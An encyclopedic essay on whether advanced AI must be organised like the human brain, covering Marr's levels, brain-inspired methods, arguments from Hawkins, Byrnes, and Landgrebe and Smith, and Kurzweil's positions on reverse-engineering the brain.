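# Must advanced AI be organised like the human brain? Kurzweil's claims and the alternatives

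## What it means for an AI to be organised like the brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and solve problems in most domains where people can, rather than in just one. Researchers disagree about whether an AGI would have to be organised like the human brain. A system's organisation, or architecture, consists of its parts, what each part computes, and how the parts connect.

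Many people assume that advanced AI would have to be organised like the human brain, because the brain is the only general intelligence anyone knows. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review written largely at the AI company DeepMind, calls the brain the "only existing proof" that such an intelligence is possible. It adds that the space of possible designs is vast and probably contains very few that work, so it makes sense to look closely at one that does. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) also treats the brain as the one example everybody agrees on, but allows that artificial systems may surpass it. A single example proves that general intelligence can exist, but doesn't show how many other designs would also work.

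Ray Kurzweil (born 1948), an American inventor, is the best-known advocate of basing AI's design on the brain. He led the development of the first software that could read print in any ordinary typeface, unveiled a reading machine for blind people in 1976, and joined Google in 2012 to work on machine learning and language. He set out his views on the brain and AI in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *How to Create a Mind* (2012), and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *How to Create a Mind* presents his theory of the neocortex.

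### The brain and its parts

The human brain weighs 1.3 to 1.5 kg and uses nearly 20% of the body's energy, according to *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025). Its signalling cells, called neurons, collect signals from other neurons. When the combined effect of these signals passes a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre. The signal reaches the next cell at a junction called a synapse, usually through a chemical that makes that cell more likely or less likely to spike. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses.

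The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain and is central to perception, language and planning. A cortical column is a narrow cylinder of neurons that runs through the layers of this sheet. Neurons in the same column tend to respond to similar inputs. Neuroscientists disagree about how far the column is a standard unit repeated across the cortex. The cerebellum, below the cortex at the back of the head, contains most of the brain's neurons and helps to time, coordinate and learn movements. The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep inside the brain that help to select actions and learn from reward.

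### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is made of units that are much simplified versions of neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and another adjustable number b, and applies a simple function f to the total. Its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Hassabis and colleagues traced the idea to the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of such units could compute logical functions.

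Training means finding weights that give good outputs, and the standard method is backpropagation. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error L between the actual and desired outputs. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change L. An update rule then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The simplest rule is w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. The computer repeats this over very many examples.

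The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Most large language models, which learn from text by predicting its next fragment, use it. A transformer turns each fragment into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then scores how relevant other fragments are to each one and mixes in their information in proportion to the scores. Many layers of attention alternate with layers of ordinary units. Performing this calculation does not by itself give a network the mental faculty called attention.

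### Marr's three levels

Whether a transformer is "like" a brain depends on which aspects of the two are compared, and researchers on all sides sort those aspects using a scheme from the British neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires knowing what it computes and why that is the right thing to compute, what procedure it uses, and what hardware the procedure runs on. He called these the levels of computational theory, of representation and algorithm, and of hardware implementation.

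Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition because addition fits what shoppers regard as fair: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The procedure might be the one taught in school, which is to write Arabic numerals, add from the right and carry. The hardware might be gears or transistors, and a child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the machine in entirely different hardware. Marr also mentioned a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that ran a standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

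The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr pointed out that connections in a brain outnumber cells by about ten thousand to one, because biological wires grow individually and in three dimensions. The conventional computers of his day had roughly as many connections as logic gates. A procedure that does many things at once therefore suited brains better than those machines, and a designer who copies the brain's procedure into other hardware may be copying a solution to a problem the hardware does not have.

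Marr himself had started with the brain's cells, proposing in 1969 that the cerebellum is a large, simple memory for motor skills. He later found the theory disappointing even if it was true, because it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. Near the end of *Vision* (1982), he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone, since feathers make sense only once one understands aerodynamics.

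### Five degrees of likeness

An AI most closely resembles the brain when it simulates the brain's cells and wiring, which is a likeness at Marr's hardware level. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this for a fruit fly. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. From the connectome of one adult fly, they built a network of 172,433 simulated neurons, each of which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires at a threshold. Without training the network, they used it to control a simulated body. Fixed rules turned odours into the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources spread over nine walled arenas. It reached only 18% when the researchers shuffled the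 wiring, keeping each neuron's number and type of connections but changing its partners. A random walk at the same speed reached about 7%. Whole brain emulation means simulating an entire brain from a scan of a particular individual, in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

A machine can instead share the brain's learning algorithm without sharing any of its anatomy. One example is temporal-difference learning, which Hassabis and colleagues traced to research on animal conditioning. If a bell regularly comes before food, and a light is later added before the bell, animals learn to respond to the light even though food has never directly followed it. The algorithm accounts for this by learning from the difference between successive predictions, without waiting for the reward itself. It computes δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), where V is the reward predicted from a situation, r is any reward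 just received and γ discounts the future. When the bell follows the light, the predicted reward rises, so δ is positive and the light's value increases. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine cells projecting to the basal ganglia carry a signal much like δ. Programs for backgammon and Go have used this family of methods, and the simplest version needs only a table of numbers, with no neurons, real or artificial.

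An AI can also resemble the brain by being divided into the same parts. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) describes a programme to build AGI from machine learning components that each imitate the function of one part of the brain and are connected in a structure modelled on the brain's own. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 is a smaller example. It stored past moments of play and replayed them to a slowly learning network. Hassabis and colleagues attributed the idea to a theory in which the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, records events quickly while the neocortex learns from them gradually. This kind of likeness is mostly about procedure, but it also involves the hardware level, because the list of parts and their connections comes from anatomy.

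In an even looser sense, a machine is organised like the brain if it has the same functions, however it achieves them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties that a general intelligence should show. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The proposed test scores a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty by the share of a sample of adults it outperforms. The framework cites Marr and deliberately ignores mechanism, so a system could do well on memory with nothing resembling a hippocampus. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar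 distinction between "structural AGI", which would replicate the brain's structure or use an equivalent architecture, and "functional AGI", which would replicate only what the brain does.

An AI can resemble the brain in behaviour only, which is the weakest likeness. The classic measure of this is the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges had five minutes with both at once. They picked GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The result depends on the conditions. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025), which used a language model and set no time limit, only one participant mistook the machine for the person.

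*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, equates behaviour with Marr's computational level. This gives behaviour slightly too much credit, because Marr also wanted to know why a computation suits its task, and a transcript of good answers doesn't show this. Functions and behaviour do both belong at the top level of his scheme, but they differ in how much they require a machine to do. A machine that passes for a person in a short chat may still be unable to learn a new skill over a month.

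Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the two ends of the scale with a hypothetical language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. In the report's terms, the diary model is a simulation, which matches outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail.

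### Necessity, sufficiency and the shortest route

People who say that AI should follow the brain may be making any of three claims. The necessity claim is that a system must be organised like the brain to reach general intelligence. The sufficiency claim is that a good enough copy of the brain's organisation would be generally intelligent. The shortest-route claim is that studying the brain is the quickest or surest way to general AI, though not the only one. Each claim could be true while the other two are false.

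Copying the brain could be sufficient for AGI without being necessary or the fastest route. An emulated human brain might work, for example, but engineers could reach AGI with an unrelated design decades before anyone can build the emulation. That delay, at least, is plausible. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that simulations approaching the size of the human brain, with simplified biology, have already run on large computing clusters, and that lack of data is a bigger obstacle than lack of computing power. Recordings of activity and maps of wiring from the same individual are very rare, and nobody can yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its structure.

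The brain could be the shortest route to AGI without being a necessary or sufficient model for it. Clues from neuroscience would then bring engineers to AGI sooner than any other source of ideas, but other designs would also succeed in time. A faithful copy of the brain's organisation might still fail because it lacked a body or an upbringing, and engineers might supply what was missing by other means. Hassabis and colleagues made the shortest-route claim without the necessity claim, describing biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement". *The whole brain architecture approach* also bases its case on speed, arguing that reference to the brain narrows an otherwise enormous space of designs.

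A brain-like organisation could also be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient, and without neuroscience being the fastest way to find it. Suppose every system that reached general intelligence had such an organisation, but the organisation achieved nothing without years of suitable experience. Engineers might still arrive at it by training large networks on data, faster than colleagues who studied the brain.

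The simulated fly's collapse after shuffling shows that its network depends on its particular wiring. It does not show that a fly's body needs a fly's wiring, because other researchers have controlled simulated fly bodies with programs written by hand or trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward). Another result from Minnick and colleagues bears on whether copying the wiring diagram is enough. In a living fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the escape jump. In the model, its signal did not reach the motor neuron for the jump until the researchers added a connection by hand to represent an electrical junction missing from the diagram. How much a copy must include to be "good enough" is therefore an open question.

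The necessity claim also depends on how closely AI must resemble the brain. It is widely accepted when it concerns only functions. Burnell and colleagues, for example, expected a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If the likeness had to extend to individual cells and synapses, the claim would rule out every transformer. Much of the current disagreement lies between these extremes. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes two sides. One argues that the brain is needlessly complex as a model for AGI, so designers should take inspiration only from high-level functions such as reasoning. The other replies that it is unrealistic to observe and implement the high level directly, so designers should start with the low-level structures.

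## The case that general AI must be modelled on the brain

Most advocates of brain-based AI believe that the brain, or one part of it, works on a fairly small number of principles, and that using these principles is either necessary for building a general intelligence or the fastest way to do it. Few want engineers to copy every neuron. Advocates disagree about which part of the brain matters and whether a different design could also work.

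### Hawkins and the neocortex

Jeff Hawkins, an American engineer who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and later co-founded the research company Numenta, comes closest to claiming that general AI must be modelled on the brain. *On Intelligence* (2004), which he wrote with Sandra Blakeslee, starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's 1978 observation that the neocortex looks much the same everywhere, whether the area deals with sight, touch or language. Mountcastle inferred that every area performs the same basic operation, and that an area is visual only because it receives signals from the eyes. Hawkins also cited experiments in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to cortex that normally handles hearing, and that cortex came to respond to visual patterns.

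Hawkins proposed that the shared operation is prediction from memory, in which the cortex stores sequences of patterns, uses them to anticipate what comes next, and learns when its predictions fail. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he gave the cortical column a larger role. He estimated that the human neocortex has about 150,000 columns, and suggested that each one learns models of whole objects by linking what it senses to a location in a reference frame, a kind of map attached to the object. When a finger moves along a coffee cup, a column uses the movement to work out the finger's new location on the cup and predict what the finger will feel there. Many columns do this at once and settle on a shared answer through their connections, a process Hawkins compared to voting.

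He concluded that an intelligent machine must learn continuously, learn by moving, hold many models of the same thing, and store knowledge in reference frames. The movement could be virtual, such as following links between web pages. He did not think the machine would need the older parts of the brain that produce fear, hunger and ambition. He therefore claimed that the machine must share the procedures (Marr's middle level) of only one region of the brain.

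Mountcastle's idea, if correct, would make Hawkins's programme much more practical, because engineers would have to discover one operation instead of hundreds. It would also support the limited claim that this operation is sufficient for vision, speech and planning, since it would already be known to handle all three. It would give much less support to the claim that the operation is necessary, because other procedures might be able to do the same things.

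### The NeuroAI programme

NeuroAI is research that combines neuroscience and AI in the hope of advancing both. The 2017 review by Hassabis and colleagues, which made the shortest-route claim, described two ways the brain can help engineers. It can suggest new algorithms, and it can validate existing ones: if neuroscientists find that the brain uses a method engineers already have, that method is a more plausible part of a general intelligence and deserves more investment.

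Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including Hawkins and the neural-network pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, also made the shortest-route claim in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They argued that AI research had concentrated on language and games, which are recent human specialities, and had neglected the skills that animals share after "over 500 million years of evolution". They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would compare an artificial animal with its living counterpart. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

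Zador and colleagues stressed that animals engage with their surroundings, adapt to new situations and use little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for more than 5,000 years, although this comparison leaves out the energy used over the course of the brain's evolution.

The embodied Turing test measures behaviour, so a robot squirrel with nothing like a squirrel's brain could pass it. The evolutionary argument also assumes that engineers will find abstract skills easier once they have the older physical ones. Language models have learned to converse and write programs without first acquiring a squirrel's agility, so engineers need not follow evolution's order. Physical skill may still prove harder, and the argument is stronger for robots.

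### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, asked which parts of the brain an AGI would need to resemble. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divided the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus and cerebellum and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. Byrnes hypothesises that it learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless at birth and become useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its wiring in much more detail. It produces innate reactions and the signals that make food rewarding and injury unpleasant.

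The two subsystems have to work together. The Learning Subsystem produces a thought or plan and predicts how the Steering Subsystem will respond. The Steering Subsystem combines those predictions with its own information, such as the state of the body, and returns a reward signal that strengthens or discourages the plan. A person can come to want a job or a diploma, for which no gene could have specified a reward, because the Learning Subsystem has linked it to outcomes that the Steering Subsystem rewards.

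Byrnes considered brain-like AGI likely enough to prepare for, but did not claim that every AGI must work this way. He defined the term broadly enough to include systems whose designers reinvented the brain's main algorithms without studying it. He also thought that a learning algorithm like the brain's, with suitable rewards and training, would be generally intelligent, which is a form of the sufficiency claim. He disagreed with Hawkins about what engineers could leave out. He thought they could omit hunger but would have to supply some other source of reward, and that their choice would largely determine the system's goals.

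### Ideas borrowed from the brain

Advocates of the shortest-route claim often point to AI's borrowing from neuroscience. Convolution is their clearest case. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple" cells that responded to an edge at a particular angle and place, and "complex" cells that responded to the same angle over a somewhat wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers of the two kinds of cell. In 1989, LeCun and his colleagues trained a related network with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes.

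A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. In one dimension, the layer's output at position i is yᵢ = f(Σₖ wₖxᵢ₊ₖ + b), where the weights w are the same for every i. The brain inspired the use of local detectors but not the exact sharing of weights, because each biological synapse has its own strength and cannot copy that of a synapse on the other side of the cortex.

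AI research on reward prediction drew on psychology and later gave neuroscientists a theory to explain their own data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s from psychologists' theories of conditioning, which were based on animals' behaviour rather than recordings of their neurons. In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern as the algorithm's prediction error, δ, which is negative when a predicted reward does not arrive.

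AI researchers found in 2017 that programs learned better if they predicted the whole range of possible rewards and not only the average. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues then looked for the same thing in mice. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that some dopamine cells behaved as though they expected large rewards and others as though they expected small ones.

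The origin of experience replay, the reuse of stored moments in DeepMind's Atari program, is less certain than Hassabis and colleagues suggested. Long-Ji Lin introduced it to reinforcement learning in 1992. His reason was practical, since a program that discards each experience after one use wastes information that was hard to collect. Marr had published an early version of the hippocampal theory in 1971, but the best-known evidence of replay came in 1994, when Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while rats explored tended to fire together again during sleep. DeepMind's team called the method biologically inspired in 2015, more than 20 years after Lin had used it.

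Some borrowings from the brain are more direct. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tried to reduce networks' tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones. Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain protects the synapses that hold earlier learning, so the team made the weights that mattered most to the old task harder to change. They did this by adding a penalty, Σᵢ (λ/2)Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², to the error on the new task, where wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection.

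Attention in language models came from an engineering problem rather than from the study of the brain. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2014 because translation programs were losing information when they compressed a long sentence into one list of numbers. Backpropagation also came from outside neuroscience, in its case from calculus.

This record supports a modest version of the shortest-route claim. Neuroscience and psychology have supplied several good ideas, and engineers who ignored them would probably have lost time. But a list of successes can't show that the brain is the best source of ideas, because it leaves out borrowed ideas that failed and successful ideas that came from statistics, physics or trial and error.

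### Requirements without a blueprint

Another way to argue for necessity is to ask what any general intelligence would need and then check whether current AI has it. Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, did this in *What General Intelligence Requires*, using AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi listed 23 requirements and examined six closely: symbols connected to things in the world, causal reasoning, embodiment, the transmission of culture, participation in institutions, and the ability to deal with other agents' incentives.

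This is a claim that certain functions and circumstances are necessary, not that AI must be modelled on the brain. Bakshi's definition of general intelligence is "agnostic about substrate and mechanism". Even on embodiment, the requirement closest to biology, the paper accepts that evidence does not support the strong claim that general intelligence requires a body. It defends only the weaker view that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot.

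Bakshi's main conclusion is that no single advance in architecture can produce AGI, because the requirements belong to different levels of description and none reduces to another. This does not follow, because two abilities can need entirely different vocabularies to describe them and still have a common cause. For example, biologists can accept that natural selection produced both wings and immune systems without reducing one to the other.

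Bakshi did offer a test of the prediction. If scores for connecting symbols to the world and for causal reasoning correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within a year, the claim that progress on one does not carry over to the other would fail. The paper's example is weaker. It cites a best competition score of about 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist brute-force search, as evidence that progress on an earlier version had not transferred. General-purpose models had already scored well above that when the paper appeared.

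### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

The claim that general AI must be modelled on the brain can also be used to argue against AGI. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur with a background in neuroscience and mathematics, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that AGI is mathematically impossible, and that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

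They defined AGI as AI that at least equals human intelligence, or copes about as well as people do with the problems around them. They wrote that the "only way to engineer such technology" is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. They argued that this requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour. The system is complex in a technical sense, which means, among other things, that it is driven by outside energy, depends on context and changes its own range of possible states. They concluded that AGI is impossible because nobody can build such a model for any complex system.

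The argument is valid, but it depends on the words "the only way". Without them, the other premises show at most that nobody can emulate the brain, which would not rule out a machine that works differently. Landgrebe and Smith knew this and devoted separate parts of the book to rejecting other strategies.

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport attacked this premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguished simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method. It emulates the other if it also follows the same procedure, perhaps down to the same data structures. Most AI researchers need only simulation. Human intelligence also covers a range, so an AGI only has to fall within that range, not reproduce a particular person.

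Landgrebe and Smith's argument faces a difficulty on either meaning of "emulation". If the word means reproducing how the brain works, their doubts about modelling it are reasonable, but they need a strong independent argument that AGI requires such emulation. If it means only behaving as intelligently as a person, AGI requires it almost by definition. But then they have to show that no mechanism could produce such behaviour, and the difficulty of modelling brains does not establish that.

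Rapaport also questioned the word "impossible". Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith gave no comparable proof. They argued that existing mathematics cannot model complex systems adequately and cited eminent physicists who doubted that any future mathematics would. Rapaport added that people act on partial models of the world, and that a model which included everything would be too unwieldy to use. He compared their argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. His reply doesn't show that another method would work, and it leaves open whether AGI is possible.

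In a later essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith put more weight on an argument about learning from data. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They illustrated a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. A single player who keeps playing will almost certainly lose about 5% a round, because the typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Machine learning systems minimise their average error on past examples, and that average predicts future error reliably only if the future resembles the past. Landgrebe and Smith argued that human life is non-ergodic, so its future never resembles its past closely enough.

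This argument applies to any system that learns from data, whether or not it resembles a brain. But the lack of a guarantee does not prove that such a system will fail. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accepted that it is much simpler than the systems they had in mind. People also learn from a limited past and face an unpredictable future. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the brain can respond well to new situations without preparation, and they regard the brain as entirely physical. On their view, then, at least one physical system has this ability, so to conclude that no machine could have it, they again need the premise that only something that works like the brain can have it.

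### One example and a requirement

Nearly every argument that general AI must be modelled on the brain relies on the brain being the only known example of general intelligence. But the brain has many features, including a folded cortex, spiking cells, a blood supply and a need for sleep. We cannot tell from one example which features produce intelligence and which merely accompany it.

Let p be the chance that humans would have a given brain feature even if general intelligence did not require it. Observing the feature in humans multiplies the odds that it is necessary by 1/p. Humans inherited most features of their brains from ancestors that were not generally intelligent, so for those features p is close to 1, and observing them is almost no evidence that they are necessary. Features found only in humans would be more informative, but there seem to be few at the level of basic structure.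 In *The human brain in numbers* (2009), Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size.

Bakshi recognised the problem and kept a feature as a requirement only if a system without it would fail across a substantial class of tasks. This is the right criterion, but applying it requires a theory of why the feature matters or examples of systems that lack it.

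New Caledonian crows make tools, yet birds have no six-layered neocortex, and their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Flexible problem solving therefore does not require a layered cortical sheet, at least up to a crow's level. But bird brains also give Hawkins some support. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, found that fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls run in a grid resembling the columns and layers of mammalian cortex. If evolution reached this circuit twice, it may be an especially good solution. Alternatively, birds and mammals may have inherited it from their common ancestor, or it may solve problems that only living neurons face.

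### Multiple realisability and universal computation

Philosophers have a more general objection to the necessity claim. Hilary Putnam argued in *Psychological Predicates* (1967) that a mental state such as pain cannot be identical to one physical state of the brain, because an octopus could be in pain with a very different nervous system. He proposed that a state is pain because of its role, which consists of its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. Anything with the right organisation would have the state, whatever it is made of, an idea known as multiple realisability.

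If Putnam was right, a general intelligence does not have to be made of neurons. His argument is much less damaging to claims about organisation, because he held that two systems share a mental state only if they share the relevant functional organisation. Hawkins could accept this and still maintain that a general intelligence must be organised like the cortex. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned Putnam's premise that one mental state can have different physical bases. They argued that philosophers exaggerate how often this happens because they compare brain states in finer detail than mental states. Neuroscientists, by contrast, routinely treat brain areas in different species as the same area.

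In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure that any other Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense, except that its memory is finite. If the brain's contribution to intelligence is computable, some program could reproduce it on an ordinary computer, without hardware wired like a brain. But that program might have to simulate a brain in detail, so universality does not rule out a need for brain-like organisation in software.

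It also does not prove that the brain is computable. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith correctly described this as a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They also noted that simulating a brain this way would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. That is a strong objection to pursuing AGI by simulating physics, but it does not apply to a program that produces intelligent behaviour in another way.

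The universal approximation theorem has similar limits. It states that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. So a network does not need the brain's many layers just to represent such a function. Landgrebe and Smith objected that the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights, or that intelligent behaviour amounts to one fixed function.

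Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table of all sensible conversations of a given length. The machine would behave intelligently with an organisation nothing like a brain's, but for an hour's conversation the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The necessity claim is therefore most defensible when limited to machines that people could build with feasible amounts of memory, energy and training. Neither Putnam's argument nor Turing's settles whether such machines must share the brain's organisation.

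## What Kurzweil claims about the brain and AI

For most of his career, Kurzweil has argued that engineers should learn the brain's methods, improve on them and combine them with methods from elsewhere. This is a claim about the shortest route to general AI. Many readers take him to mean that copying the human brain is the only route, but his own texts rarely go that far. A few of his sentences do say that AI needs something, and how much they commit him to the stronger claim depends on what exactly he thought it needed.

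### Scanning, modelling and extracting principles

Kurzweil turned to the brain partly to answer an objection. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but complained that software was not, and that Kurzweil just assumed intelligent software would appear. In a reply published on the website Edge in about 2001, Kurzweil said he had a "specific and detailed scenario" for getting that software. Engineers would reverse-engineer the brain, which means working out its principles of operation so that they can be used in a machine.

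He described the scenario in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Scanners would record the brain's structure and activity in ever finer detail. Researchers would use the data to build mathematical models of particular regions and check simulations of those regions against experiments on real brains. Once engineers understood a region's algorithms, they could refine and extend them, run them on much faster hardware, and combine them with existing AI methods. Kurzweil's main example was a model of human hearing by the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts. Watts used studies of particular types of neuron and their connections to build software with five parallel pathways that could locate and identify sounds in real time.

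In Marr's terms, Kurzweil wanted the brain's procedures, and would study its hardware only to discover them. He did not expect engineers to copy every connection, because he thought that brain regions were highly repetitive, that much of their fine detail was random, and that a whole region was often easier to describe than one of its neurons. He compared this to electronics, where the physics of a single transistor is complicated but a few formulas can describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers.

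Kurzweil treated uploading, his term for copying a particular person's brain, as a separate and later project. He wrote that someone could in theory upload a brain without understanding it, but that this was "unlikely to work" in practice because nobody would know which details mattered. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and uploading to succeed by the end of the 2030s. On that timetable, uploading would arrive about ten years too late to be the first route to human-level AI.

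Kurzweil also does not seem to have thought, when he wrote the book, that the brain was the only possible source of AI. He called studying the brain the "most compelling scenario", which implies that there are others. He pointed out that the brain probably does not learn by backpropagation, since the backward connections this requires did not seem to exist, but he still credited the method with solving a wide range of pattern-recognition problems. He also expected the finished systems to combine brain-derived and other techniques.

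He put the point more strongly in an interview with the law professor Glenn Reynolds, excerpted on Econlib (2005), where he said that to get the software, "we need to reverse-engineer the human brain". A few sentences later he said that understanding the brain would "expand the toolkit" available to AI researchers, which implies that they already had other tools. He may have meant that the existing tools were good enough for some tasks, but that engineers needed the brain's methods to match people where people still did better, such as in recognising patterns. On that reading, he was claiming that engineers have to study the brain to find the right methods, which leaves open how much the resulting machine would resemble a brain.

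### The replies to Myers and Allen

In August 2010 the biologist PZ Myers, reacting to press reports of a talk, accused Kurzweil of thinking that scientists could work out the brain from the genome. Kurzweil denied this in an open letter. He wrote that the goal of reverse-engineering the brain, as with any other system, was to understand its principles of operation, which engineers could then apply in materials much faster than living cells. He compared this to aviation, which exploits Bernoulli's principle, a law relating a fluid's pressure to its speed.

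The comparison suggests a very loose likeness, since an airliner and a bird have little in common beyond the physics of flight. It also differs from Kurzweil's use of aircraft five years earlier, in 2005, as an example of an older style of engineering that ignored nature's designs and that he thought technology was moving away from. The history gives him little support either. Daniel Bernoulli published his principle in 1738 in a treatise on fluids, and he did not discover it by dissecting birds. The analogy shows that engineers can build on a principle once they know it, but not that a living example is the best place to look for one.

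Kurzweil made his clearest statement a year later. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves had argued in the magazine *Technology Review* that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that at least the scientific understanding would not come in time.

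In his reply, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen did not seem to have read the 2005 book. He said he had never proposed simulating an entire brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. Researchers would learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, and would use what they learned to guide the design of intelligent systems. He wrote that he was looking for "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI". This comes close to stating the shortest-route claim outright, because the work could presumably go on without such methods, only more slowly.

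The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that emulations of human brains may arrive before other human-level AI, quoted this passage in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thought Kurzweil was optimistic about neuroscience and therefore expected researchers to understand the brain's organisation and build on it. Hanson expected slow progress, so he found it more likely that engineers would copy a brain before they understood it. One of Hanson's readers thought that Kurzweil had toned down his position in response to critics, while another pointed out that his books had always put AI before emulation. Kurzweil had mainly changed his emphasis by 2011. The 2005 text already contains the hybrid systems and the warning about copying without understanding, which mostly supports the second reader.

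### "Needed" for language

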